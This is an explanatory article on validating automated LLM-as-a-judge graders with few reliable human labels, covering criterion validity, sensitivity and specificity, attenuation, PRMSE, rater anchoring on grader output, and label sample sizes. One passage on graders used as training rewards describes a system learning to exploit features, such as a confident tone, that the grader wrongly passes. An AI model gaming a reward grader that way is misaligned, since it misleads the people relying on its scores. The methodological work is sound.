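# Validating automated graders of AI outputs with few reliable labels

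## What it means to validate an automated grader

An automated grader is a program that assigns a score or verdict to an AI system's output, such as an answer, a summary or a piece of advice. The grader is usually a language model that receives the output, often with the question that prompted it and a rubric (written scoring rules), and returns a grade. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge". Some graders are smaller models trained on past human ratings, such as COMET, which scores machine translations. Others use a checklist that a language model has generated for the task. All of them can grade thousands of outputs in the time a person needs for a few dozen, but all of them make mistakes. Validating a grader means gathering evidence on whether its scores support the conclusions people intend to draw from them.

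That evidence normally comes from a labelled sample, a small set of outputs graded by people or another source that there is good reason to trust. Labelling takes a lot of time. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, needed an estimated 200 person-hours to label the feedback that five language models had written on 366 faulty high-school Python programs. There were about 5,000 comments, so each took a little over two minutes, in a subject where a competent programmer can settle most cases. Medical or legal answers presumably take longer. Rare failures add to the work because, as Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy*, nobody knows which outputs are bad until somebody has labelled them, so raters have to read many acceptable outputs to find a few violations.

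Money does not solve every problem here. Some decisive outcomes arrive late. Whether a tutoring system's advice helped a student, for example, may only show in an exam months afterwards. People also disagree about what counts as good. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, draw on a review of twenty years of human evaluation of generated text, which found no shared practice, vague instructions to raters and qualities that researchers often left undefined. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) would allow graders to replace people where stakes are low and the quality is well defined. In safety assessment and mental health, where experts are hard to find, it holds that expert ratings remain the standard.

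### Reliability, validity and the criterion

Reliability is how far scores stay the same when somebody repeats the measurement. The *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* from ETS, an American testing organisation, describes it by comparing two occasions of testing between which the test taker's knowledge has not really changed. For a grader, this means submitting the same output twice, or under a slightly reworded prompt, and comparing the scores. Validity concerns whether the scores mean what people take them to mean. Chehbouni and colleagues treat random error, which scatters repeated scores, as a problem of reliability, and systematic error, which pushes scores the same way every time, as a problem of validity. Repetition alone reveals only random error, so a grader that passed every answer would appear perfectly reliable even though its scores could not separate good answers from bad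 ones.

Catching systematic error requires an outside standard, which psychologists call the criterion. For graders, it is usually a set of careful human labels. Criterion validity is how well a grader's scores match or predict the criterion. McGraw Hill's *Psychological Testing and Assessment* defines it as concurrent when the criterion is measured at the same time as the score, for example when raters label outputs in the same week that the grader scores them. It is predictive when the criterion is a later outcome, such as whether code that the grader passed later broke in use. Predictive evidence is often closer to what people care about, but the system that wrote the outputs may be out of service by the time that evidence arrives. Most published checks of language-model graders are concurrent, and many authors classify them as "convergent validity", which means agreement with another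 accepted measure of the same thing.

In either form, the credibility of the comparison depends on how relevant, reliable and valid the criterion is, according to *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint handbook of three American professional associations (AERA, APA and NCME). SummEval, a widely used benchmark of summaries with human scores, shows how such a comparison can go wrong. Its raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries side by side. Chehbouni and colleagues examined three later papers that tested language-model graders against those scores. The graders used other scales (1 to 3, 1 to 100) or compared summaries in pairs, and in one paper their instructions did not define fluency. A high correlation is hard to interpret when the human raters and the grader had different instructions.

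### Anchors and calibration

The term "anchor", borrowed from educational testing, can be confusing because it has two meanings. NCME's *Assessment Glossary* defines anchor items as test questions that appear on two or more forms of a test to put the forms on one scale. The counterpart for graders is an output with a known label or score, which the grader scores repeatedly to hold the scale fixed. Rubric writers also use "anchor" for a written description of what earns a given score, such as "4: answers the question but omits an important caveat". ETS calls something close to this a "performance level descriptor", and for graders we can call it a "level description". The distinction matters because a change in an anchor item's score reveals drift, whereas a level description is part of the instructions, and the grader may start to apply it differently without anyone noticing.

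"Calibration" is more ambiguous still. NCME lists three senses: relating scores on tests that differ in reliability, estimating the parameters of a statistical model of test items, and bringing human scorers to a desired level of agreement. For an automated grader, calibration means fitting or checking the relationship between its scores and the corresponding human scores or pass rates. If people accept 70% of the answers that a grader scores at 8 out of 10, then an 8 means a 70% chance of acceptance, not 80%. Papers on language-model graders also use "calibration set" to mean simply a labelled sample.

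### Two graders and sixty labels

In an invented example, an AI system has written 2,000 answers. Careful raters labelled a random 60 of them and found that 48 pass and 12 fail. Two automated graders gave pass-or-fail verdicts on all 2,000, and their verdicts on the 60 labelled answers were as follows.

Grader A (invented data):

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label: pass | 44 | 4 | 48 |
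| Human label: fail | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Total | 47 | 13 | 60 |

Grader B (invented data):

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label: pass | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| Human label: fail | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Total | 59 | 1 | 60 |

The two graders differ little in raw agreement. Grader A matches the human label on 53 of the 60 answers, or 88%, and grader B on 49, or 82%. But 48 of the 60 answers are good, so a program that passed every answer without reading it would match the human label on 48, or 80%, only one fewer than grader B.

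Three other numbers bring the difference out. Sensitivity is the share of truly good outputs that the grader passes: 44/48 = 0.917 for A and 48/48 = 1.00 for B. Specificity is the share of truly bad outputs that it fails: 9/12 = 0.75 for A and 1/12 = 0.083 for B. Youden's J, a statistic from diagnostic testing, combines them:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J equals 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. Grader A has a J of 0.67 and grader B has 0.083. Grader B is close to a collapsed grader, one whose scores barely vary even though the quality of the outputs does.

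Some real graders behave this way. Jain and colleagues had 14 language models grade the programming feedback described above. Most of them passed over 96% of the valid comments and caught under 25% of the invalid ones, but their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest specificity, 53.5%, but the lowest sensitivity, 83.8%. The study covered only one task and used models from 2025 or earlier. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, three of the four graders (Grok, Gemini and Fanar) were also lenient, missing violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers. For Fanar, the ratio was as high as twenty to one. Language-model graders are not always lenient, though. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites work in which they gave essays lower scores than humans did.

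Raw agreement at least ranks the better grader first in the invented example, but it does not always do so. Collot and colleagues give a case of 1,000 outputs, 83 of which were violations. One grader caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while a second caught 47 and raised 69. The second has higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), but the first has higher J (0.61 against 0.49). They call choosing by accuracy wrong, which is correct if the grader will be used to compare systems. A team that has to investigate every alarm by hand might still reasonably prefer the second grader, since the first catches only 16 more violations and raises 64 more false alarms.

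Both invented tables also assume that the graders returned a verdict on every answer, but real graders often do not. About 9.7% of the verdicts in the programming study were missing or unusable. Missing verdicts may not be random. Fanar's safety filter disproportionately blocked grading of responses that violated the norms under test. Dropping such cases removes bad outputs from the table, so the number of missing verdicts should appear next to it.

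### Validity belongs to a use

Whether grader A is valid depends on how its scores are interpreted and used. AERA, APA and NCME reject the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" because evidence supports a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use, and each further use needs its own evidence. Shepard (2016) defends including both interpretation and use in the definition of validity. Critics, in a long-running dispute about tests of people, object that this confuses what a score means with whether acting on it is wise. For graders, the combined definition has a practical advantage, because the same error rates can be harmless for one purpose and disqualifying for another. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) likewise ask that a grader be adequate for a stated purpose, user and setting in *LLJ Cards*, a set of reporting questions for users of language-model graders.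 Most uses of graders fall under four purposes.

One is ranking systems. Suppose that one system's true pass rate is 50% and another's is 80%. The share of answers that a grader passes is

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collot and colleagues show that the difference between two systems' measured rates is J times the true difference. Grader A would therefore report about 58% and 78%, shrinking a gap of 30 points to 20. Grader B would report about 96% and 98%. The order is still right, but sampling noise would easily hide a gap of two and a half points. These calculations assume that a grader's error rates are the same for both systems. Jain and colleagues rely on a similar assumption and call it strong. If a grader passes long answers too readily, it will favour the wordier system even if the grader's J is high.

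Estimating a pass rate is more demanding than ranking systems, because a grader that marks every system down by the same amount ranks them correctly but gets every rate wrong. Grader A passes 47 of the 60 answers, or 78%, which is close to the true 80% only because its four wrongly failed answers happen to nearly offset its three wrongly passed ones. On the weaker system above, it would overstate the pass rate by eight points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives the general pattern, in which an imperfect grader overstates low pass rates and understates high ones, and corrects for it with error rates estimated from human labels.

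When a grader acts as a gate, deciding whether a user sees each output, bad outputs it passes and good outputs it blocks no longer cancel out. Of the 47 sampled answers that grader A passes, 3 (6%) are bad. Grader B passes 59, of which 11 (19%) are bad, hardly better than the 20% users would see with no gate. If grader A's error rates held across all 2,000 answers, and 80% of them were good, it would release about 100 bad answers and block about 130 good ones. Those error rates may be acceptable for restaurant tips but too high for drug doses.

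High agreement is especially misleading for this use. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) found this when it tested whether language models could identify faulty pairs in BLiMP, a benchmark of English sentence pairs in which one sentence should be grammatical and the other ungrammatical. The models matched the majority of human raters on 94 to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they found only 9 to 20% of the faulty pairs, while one person working alone found 47%.

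The last use is as a training reward, where developers train a system to produce whatever the grader scores highly. Under grader B, 11 of the 12 bad answers would earn the same reward as good ones, so training would do little to remove their faults. Grader A is much safer at first, but its three false passes could become more common as training changes the outputs. If those three answers share some feature, such as a confident tone, the system can learn to produce that feature often, and specificity on the new outputs may fall far below 0.75. The 60 labels would then no longer represent the system's answers, so a grader used this way needs fresh labels as training proceeds.

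Whatever its use, a grader has to be validated on the quantity that people will rely on. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reports rates that combine several grader decisions into one label per response. The combined label could be wrong even if most of the decisions were right, so six raters (four people and two language models) checked the combined labels rather than the individual decisions.

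### How published work validates its graders

Many researchers skip validation. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 papers on natural-language generation from four major conferences between 2020 and 2025. Language-model graders appeared in under 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, overtaking human evaluation at 43%. Of the 679 papers that used such graders over the whole period, 254 (37.4%) explicitly compared them with human judgments. The survey's headline figure of under 8% is lower because it divides by all 3,334 papers, most of which had no such grader to validate. In 2025, 16% of all papers validated a language-model grader, about a third of those that used one.

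Cost does not explain all of the gap. Another 179 papers ran both a grader and a human evaluation without comparing the two, although 76.3% of them measured at least one quality with both. Among papers that did compare them, agreement varied by quality. In a subset of 70 papers that people read by hand, median correlations were moderately high for overall quality but near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence. A high correlation on overall quality is therefore weak evidence that a grader will agree with people on a single rubric item.

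The survey used language models to read the papers and extract the facts. In a check of 90 papers, the models' answers about whether a validation was present matched those of human readers 88.9% of the time. The count of 254 is therefore an estimate, but the errors would have to be large and mostly in one direction for validation to be common rather than a minority practice.

Social scientists check more often, at least in their leading journals, but narrowly. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) screened 2,143 papers and found 27 that used a language model to measure a social concept, in 50 separate tasks. Most of these tasks labelled existing data such as posts or headlines, which is similar to grading but not the same. For 8 tasks, in 6 papers, the researchers reported no validation. For 39 tasks (38 in the survey's own chart), they compared the model's measurements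 with an accepted standard, which was human labels or survey answers in 30 cases. Of the 42 tasks with any validation, 28 had only one kind of evidence.

The quality of the standard varied too. Some studies never reported whether their raters agreed with one another, and others compared the model with off-the-shelf software that nobody had tested on the task. In one case, humans labelled only 50 of 68,000 posts. The small number of labels is a bigger problem than the small fraction, since a random sample of 50 would give estimates about as precise for 68,000 posts as for 2,000. A category that makes up 2% of posts would appear on average once in such a sample, and one example cannot show whether the model recognises it.

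According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either treat the grader's output as the truth or apply rule-of-thumb fixes such as averaging over several prompts. Chehbouni and colleagues write in *LLJ Cards* that researchers who do validate a grader usually report only one correlation, with a reference they chose themselves.

*SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether language models respect the norms of research integrity, validated its two automated graders more thoroughly. Three people independently labelled 1,000 of the 21,600 responses, 200 from each of five ways of framing the request. The graders agreed with the human majority on 90.8% and 91.5% of the cases they graded, with kappa, a measure that discounts agreement expected by chance, at 0.857 and 0.868. Because the sample covered every framing, it also showed that agreement was lowest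 on requests that hid their purpose, where the human raters also agreed least with one another.

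## Making the few human labels reliable

When human raters disagree, as they did most often on SciIntBench's disguised requests, part of a grader's apparent error may come from the labels. In the invented example, only 12 of the 60 answers carry a "fail" label. If two of those labels were mistakes, a grader that judged every answer correctly would pass those two answers, and its measured specificity would be 10/12, or 0.83. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, point out that random label mistakes often do little harm to a system trained on them but can badly distort an evaluation based on them.

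### From a definition to a finished label

Raters first need a specific definition of a good answer. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, gives the example of a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but omits the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules are accurate, and another fails it because a citizen who relied on it would apply too late. Telling both reviewers that a good answer lets a citizen apply successfully would settle the disagreement, while telling them to judge "helpfulness" would not.

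Each score level then needs a description and at least one example. For pass-or-fail labels, the most useful examples are an answer that barely passes and one that barely fails, each with a sentence explaining why. Chehbouni and colleagues list missing examples and unclear rating scales among the reasons raters understand a task differently from the researchers who set it. The grader should receive the same definition and levels as the raters.

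Raters next practise on outputs from outside the labelled sample, because they will discuss the practice outputs. With a crowd of strangers, screening may have to replace practice. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 15 people to label the same 19 conversation excerpts. They then took four questions on which 13 or 14 of the 15 had agreed and mixed some of them into the main task as hidden checks. Across the experiment, raters failed 11.6% of the checks. Questions this easy catch inattentive raters, but not those who misread the rubric only in hard cases.

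After practice, raters should work alone, without seeing one another's labels or the grader's. Loukina and colleagues advise spreading the outputs over several raters, so that one person's severity does not affect a whole batch, and choosing at random which outputs get a second label. If only difficult outputs got one, raters would look less reliable than they are. In a sample of 60, there is little reason to give only some outputs a second label, since labelling all of them again would take a little over two hours at the pace of the programming study.

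Someone then has to settle the disagreements, a step called adjudication. Averaging the labels or taking a majority vote is quick but hides why the raters disagreed, and Tallam argues that different causes need different remedies. If a rater overlooked a date, the adjudicator corrects the label. If the rubric never mentioned deadlines, the team changes the rubric and rechecks the earlier batches. If the question lacked essential context, there may be no right label. If the raters disagree about priorities, such as whether a customer-service bot should offer a refund or first try to fix the fault, the organisation that runs the bot should decide, because that is a policy choice.

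Adjudicators should not see the grader's verdicts either. Rechecking only the answers on which the grader and the label differ saves time, but it corrects label errors that lower measured agreement and leaves those that raise it. Agreement would then rise even if the grader had not improved.

The team should keep the original labels alongside the final ones, because two people will agree more after discussing an answer than they did independently. It should also record how it combined the labels. In ASAP, a widely used collection of scored essays, the official score is the sum of two raters' scores for some essay prompts and the lower or higher of the two for others. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026), which uses test theory to calculate the highest agreement a grader could reach, had to rebuild many of these scores because its calculation assumes a mean or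 a sum. Tallam cites, without naming it, an analysis of 284 papers on long-form text generation, which found that more than half of the papers gave no figure for agreement among raters and under a third explained how they resolved disagreements.

### How noisy labels weaken a correlation

Classical test theory, the standard statistical model of test scores, splits a human score H into a true score T and a random error E. The true score has a technical meaning here: it is the average that an endless supply of similar raters would give the same answer. The error averages zero and is unrelated to T, so the variances add up:

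Var(H) = Var(T) + Var(E)

The reliability of the human scores is the share of their variance that comes from true scores, Var(T) / Var(H). A grader's score M splits in the same way into a stable part G, its average over many runs, and a random error that changes from run to run. If the errors of raters and grader are unrelated to each other and to the stable parts, they contribute nothing to the covariance, so Cov(H, M) = Cov(T, G). They do still enlarge the variances of H and M. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations, and therefore

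observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of human scores × reliability of grader scores)

Psychologists call this loss attenuation. If human labels have a reliability of 0.64, even a perfect grader, with a true correlation of 1 and no random error, correlates with them at √0.64 = 0.80. A grader with a true correlation of 0.90 and a reliability of 0.81 would correlate with the same labels at 0.90 × √(0.64 × 0.81) ≈ 0.65. Someone who expected a correlation near 1 might reject that grader.

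If two raters work independently and are equally error-prone, the correlation between their scores estimates the reliability of one rater's scores. A perfect grader should correlate with a single rater at the square root of that reliability. Loukina and colleagues tested a nearly perfect scoring system on 10,000 simulated responses with known true scores, using raters who correlated with each other at 0.65. The system correlated with single raters at 0.80, close to the predicted √0.65 = 0.81. In ASAP, which contains real essays, agreement between raters ranges from 0.63 to 0.85 depending on the essay prompt. A perfect grader would therefore correlate with a single rater at about 0.79 on the prompt with the lowest agreement and 0.92 on the prompt with the highest.

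A second label helps because averaging k independent raters divides the error variance by k. If one rater has a reliability of 0.64, the average of two has a reliability of 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.36/2) = 0.78. This raises the highest correlation a perfect grader can have with the labels from 0.80 to 0.88.

Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling also gives an estimate of how well the grader's scores track the true scores. An observed 0.60 becomes 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. This estimate is imprecise with only 60 answers. If two raters correlate at 0.64 on 60 answers, the usual 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.46 to 0.77, so the corrected figure could lie anywhere between 0.68 and 0.88, even ignoring the uncertainty in the 0.60. Both the raw and the corrected figure belong in the write-up.

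The formula also holds only if the errors are unrelated. Chehbouni and colleagues cite work in which very uncertain human labels made a grader's correlation look artificially high. A grader is therefore not necessarily better than its correlation with noisy labels suggests.

### Judging a grader against the error-free score

Educational testers have a measure that builds the correction in. Proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE, goes back to a 2008 paper by the statistician Shelby Haberman on when subscores of a test are worth reporting, and Loukina and colleagues recommend it for automated scoring. It asks how much better the grader predicts true scores than a constant guess at their mean would:

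PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared difference between M and T) / Var(T)

A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the grader does no better than the constant. Nobody can observe T for a single answer, but outputs with two independent scores show how large the raters' errors are on average, which is enough to remove the effect of those errors from the numerator and denominator. In the following invented data, two raters and a grader scored six answers from 1 to 5.

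| Answer | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater average | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |

The raters differ by one point on four answers, so their squared differences add up to 4. Dividing by twice the number of answers gives a rater error variance of 4/12 = 0.33. The six rater averages have a variance of 1.40, but an average of two scores contains half the error variance, 0.17. Subtracting that leaves a variance of 1.23 for the true scores. The mean squared difference between the grader and the rater averages is 2/6 = 0.33, and subtracting half the error variance from this too leaves 0.17. PRMSE is then 1 − 0.17/1.23 = 0.86. Without subtracting rater error, it would be 1 − 0.33/1.40 = 0.76.

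Six answers are far too few for real use. For example, if the grader had given answer 2 a score of 2 instead of 3, PRMSE would be exactly 1, even though the grader would still differ from the rater average on four of the six answers.

With enough data, PRMSE gives nearly the same result whether the human raters are good or poor. Loukina and colleagues evaluated one simulated system against pairs of raters of varying quality. The system's true R², the uncorrected counterpart of PRMSE, was 0.80. When they used each pair's average score as the reference, R² ranged from 0.43 to 0.71, while PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82. A common shortcut is to subtract the correlation between grader and human from the correlation between two humans. This ranked some nearly perfect systems below mediocre ones when different systems were evaluated against different raters.

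But "enough" means at least 1,000 outputs with two scores each, or perhaps 500 if the raters' scores correlate above 0.65. With 100, PRMSE estimates for the same system spanned a range of 0.26 when rater agreement was average and 1.01 when it was poor. Some estimates were near 1.6, which is impossible for the true value and signals that the sample is too small. A team with 60 labels should not rest a decision on PRMSE. If the same raters have already double-scored several hundred similar outputs under the same rubric, the team could use the error variance from those scores, assuming the new outputs are equally hard to score.

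Casabianca and colleagues write in a research memorandum for ETS that no widely accepted threshold exists for using an automated scoring model. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026), on language-model graders for schools, instead compares the grader's PRMSE with that of a second human rater, which at least ties the standard to human performance on the same task. PRMSE is unnecessary for choosing between two graders checked on the same labels, because it does not change their order. It is more useful for comparing results across studies whose raters differ in quality.

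### Why raters must not see the grader's output first

Checking a grader's verdict seems faster than labelling from scratch, and many companies describe the result as human-reviewed. Schroeder and colleagues tested how seeing a model's suggestions affects people's labels, in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers and over 7,000 annotations. In the main part, workers read 200 excerpts from New York community conversations about vaccines and Covid-19, and marked which of 20 themes each one contained. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups worked unaided. Others saw themes suggested by a language model, either as a text list, as a list that disclosed the AI source, or as highlighted choices.

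Without suggestions, the workers' majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. When workers saw GPT-4's suggestions, the overlap rose to between 81 and 87%, however the suggestions were displayed. Full agreement among the five workers rose from 8% to 38% when the suggestions appeared as highlighted choices. A team that saw only the higher agreement among workers could mistake it for evidence of a clear rubric and well-trained raters.

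The effect on validation was just as large. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. F1 combines the share of the model's themes that were right with the share of the right themes it found. Llama 3.1, tested the same way, went from 0.44 to 0.79, and neither model had changed between the two comparisons. The number of excerpts labeled with one rare theme, people basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19.

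The workers also took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, at 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds unaided, though part of the difference may come from an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. They did report more confidence in their answers when they had the suggestions.

Some suggestions may have corrected real oversights. The experiment cannot rule this out, because the task was deliberately subjective and had no answer key. But even if the suggestions improved the labels, those labels would not be independent evidence about a grader that had helped write them, so they would be unfit for validating it. Experts may be harder to sway than crowdworkers, but the experiment did not test this.

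*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) shows how differently people can respond before and after they see a grader's work. In this benchmark, a language model graded answers to 615 questions from business-school cases, using checklists that another model had drawn up from the instructors' solutions. Three people with experience of grading such cases checked the results. For each answer, they wrote their own checklist and scored the answer against it before the software showed them the automated checklist and score.

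On the ten answers that all three had judged, their independent scores correlated at 0.54 with the automated ones. After seeing the automated work, they rated all of the checklists and 96% of the scores "acceptable" or "mainly acceptable". In 74% of comparisons, they preferred the automated score to their own or considered the two equivalent.

These figures measure different things, since a rater can find a score acceptable without having been likely to give it. Only the independent scores can show that the grader was more lenient than the raters, by 6.4 percentage points on average. The raters also account for part of the low correlation. Their own scores fell within ten points of one another in 46.7% of pairs, hardly more often than the grader's fell within ten points of theirs (40%), and each rater used a different checklist. The study had only ten answers and no comparison group, so it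 cannot establish how much of the later approval came from having seen the automated score. Patel and colleagues claim only that the grader points in the same direction as expert judgment, and ten answers are weak evidence even for that. Having raters score independently before they see the automated score is still worth copying, because it collects their opinions on the grader without letting those opinions contaminate the labels.

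### When more than one label is defensible

Some disagreement among raters remains even with good definitions and careful adjudication. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two causes. A task is ambiguous if it leaves out context that raters would need, such as what a speaker meant, and vague if it rests on a loosely defined concept such as "stereotype". Either can leave an output with no single correct label.

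Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, show how the usual procedure goes wrong when raters consider several options reasonable. Most rating tasks make them choose only one. Suppose ten raters read an answer. Four think only "pass" is defensible, one thinks only "fail" is, and five would accept either. If those five all choose "pass", the answer gets nine votes to pass. If they all choose "fail", it gets four, and a majority vote labels it a failure, even though the raters' opinions of the answer are the same.

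The model behind this argument is

O = F(Eθ)

Here θ lists the shares of raters who, on careful reading, would endorse each set of options ("pass" only, "fail" only, or both). E holds the probabilities of careless mistakes, F describes how raters pick one option from the set they endorse, and O is the resulting distribution of votes. θ cannot be determined from the votes alone, because many combinations of θ, E and F produce the same O. The model assumes that all raters make mistakes at the same rate and choose in the same way, which is presumably not true of real raters.

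A grader that resolves doubtful cases differently from the raters will look wrong on many answers where its verdict was defensible, while another may look better because it happens to share the raters' habit. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial language models grade the toxicity of comments in Civil Comments, a public dataset. The usual methods selected a grader that performed as much as 34% worse than the one selected by methods that allowed for several reasonable labels. The study used one dataset, and people are known to disagree about toxicity, so the loss may well be smaller for something like factual accuracy.

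Raters can tick every verdict they consider reasonable, or the form can offer a third option, "either", and tell raters to use it whenever both verdicts are defensible. This adds little work when the sample is small. For the 60 answers in the running example, it would take a few more seconds per label. The team can then report the grader's agreement with the raters on the clear answers, and separately report how often it passed the others.

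This also limits the use of attenuation corrections and PRMSE, since both treat every difference between raters as random error. If half the raters think medical answers should always recommend a doctor and half find that advice patronising, the "true score" is a midpoint that no rater agrees with. Correcting for the raters' "error" would reward a grader for predicting that midpoint. Adjudication notes show whether disagreements were mostly slips or differences of principle, so they should be read before any correction is applied.

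### Whether human labels deserve to be the criterion

Chehbouni and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Researchers usually defend a grader by showing that it correlates with human judgments, but this only helps if those judgments measure the intended quality. They cite the vague instructions described earlier and interviews with people who build text-generation systems. The interviewees were unsure what expertise raters need and tended to reuse benchmarks made for other tasks.

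Raters can agree closely and still be wrong, because they may share a misunderstanding. Corrections for noise do not remove shared errors. PRMSE measures how well a grader predicts the raters' long-run average. If every rater is too easily impressed by a confident tone, that average will be too high for confident-sounding outputs, and a grader with the same bias could reach a PRMSE close to 1.

One reply is that most of this evidence concerns carelessly collected labels, which a team can avoid. The criticism of SummEval, for example, applies much less when raters and grader use the same definition and scale. Giving up human labels would not remove the problem either. Chehbouni and colleagues themselves cite findings that language models often apply their own idea of a quality instead of the prompt's definition, and that they confuse separate qualities such as fluency and relevance.

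Patel and colleagues defend their grader more modestly. They do not expect it to agree exactly with people on open-ended answers, but consider it suitable for tracking relative progress between models. A bias that affects all systems equally would not change such comparisons. But the comparisons fail if one system sounds more confident than another and both the raters and the grader reward confidence. Even an equal bias would distort absolute results, which the paper also reports, including scores above 87% for the two leading models in its main comparison.

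Careful procedure cannot remove a bias that all the raters share, so reliable labels also require evidence beyond the raters' own judgment. When a quality can be checked against facts, such as whether a drug dose is correct, raters can use a reference source, and outputs with planted errors can test both the raters and the grader. Qualities such as tact have no reference source, so the labels are the judgments of particular people. Anyone reporting a grader's agreement with those labels should say who the raters were, how they were chosen and what they were asked to judge.

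## Choosing which outputs to label, and how many

Careful labelling cannot make up for a sample with too few bad outputs. In the invented example, the team can estimate grader A's specificity only from the 12 bad answers, however reliable the other 48 labels are.

### The rarer class sets the precision

Grader A caught 9 of the 12 bad answers, which gives an exact binomial 95% interval for its specificity of about 0.43 to 0.95. It might therefore miss one bad answer in twenty, or more than half of them. Its sensitivity is known more precisely, because it passed 44 of 48 good answers, for an interval of 0.80 to 0.98. Grader B caught 1 of the 12 bad answers, for a specificity interval of 0.00 to 0.38. Twelve bad answers are enough to show that A catches more of them than B, but too few to show whether A catches enough to act as a gate.

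Halving the width of such an interval takes roughly four times as many failures. For planning, a simple approximation is good enough:

failures needed ≈ 1.96² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / margin²

If specificity is near 0.75 and the team wants to estimate it to within 0.10, it needs about 72 labeled failures. Dividing 72 by the failure rate gives the number of randomly chosen outputs to label.

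| Failure rate | Random labels to find 12 failures | Random labels to find 72 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | 360 |
| 5% | 240 | 1,440 |
| 2% | 600 | 3,600 |

At the pace of the programming study, 600 labels would take one rater about 24 hours. The numbers in the table are also averages. At a 2% failure rate, almost half of all random samples of 600 would contain fewer than 12 failures.

### Labels that build a grader cannot also validate it

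If the team reads the three bad answers that grader A passed and adds a rule to its prompt for each one, the revised grader may catch all 12 bad answers, and the exact interval would be 0.74 to 1. But the team wrote the rules to fit those answers, so the result is weak evidence of how the grader handles bad answers that nobody has read. The same problem arises if a developer copies labelled answers into the prompt as examples or uses the labels to choose a pass mark. Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, therefore assume that the grader was built on entirely separate data.

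A popular rule for dividing up the labels comes from skills.sh's *Validate Evaluator* (2026), an instruction file for coding agents that also appears in hamel.dev's *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*. The rule is to collect about 100 labels per type of failure, half passes and half fails. The developer uses roughly 15 as examples in the prompt, then revises the grader against another 45 until sensitivity and specificity both exceed 90%, or at least 80%. The developer saves the last 40 for a single final test.

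Keeping the final test separate is sound, and *Validate Evaluator* warns that results on the development labels are optimistic. But the final test contains only about 20 bad outputs. If a grader catches 18 of them, the interval for its specificity is roughly 0.68 to 0.99. A grader with a true specificity of 0.80 would catch 18 or more about one time in five. Even catching all 20 leaves the lower end of the interval at 0.83, and raising it above 0.90 would take 36 bad outputs without a miss. The rule would expose a grader like B, but it can't establish that a grader's specificity is above 90%.

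Finding 50 bad outputs by random sampling takes about 250 labels if 20% of outputs are bad, and about 2,500 if 2% are.

Dividing 60 random labels in the same proportions would leave 24 for the final test, about 5 of them for bad outputs. If the grader caught 4 of those 5, the interval for the share it catches would run from 0.28 to 0.99, which is nearly useless. A team with 60 labels should keep all of them for validation and build the grader from other material, such as the written definition, invented examples and the outputs the raters practised on. With 100 random labels, it could perhaps use 20 for development, since the other 80 would still include about 16 bad outputs.

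Cross-validation gets more out of a small sample by repeatedly building the grader on part of the labels and testing it on the rest. This works when a program builds the grader, but not when someone who has already read all the labels writes its prompt. If the final test leads to further changes, the changed grader must be tested on new labels.

### Random, stratified and uncertainty-driven samples

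In a simple random sample, every output has the same chance of getting a label, here 60 in 2,000, or 3%. Unweighted averages over the sample are therefore unbiased estimates for the whole set. The same labels can also validate a different grader later. The drawback is that the number of bad outputs in the sample is left to chance.

Stratified sampling divides the outputs into groups (strata) using something known before labelling, such as the topic or the grader's confidence, and then samples at random within each group. Under proportional allocation, each group's share of the labels matches its share of the outputs. No group is then over- or under-represented by chance, and every label still has the same weight. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* uses this method with equal-sized groups based on the grader's confidence.

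Neyman allocation, a classic method from survey statistics, gives more labels to groups where quality varies more. Each group's share is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its scores. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* similarly advises collecting more human ratings where the grader's scores predict them poorly.

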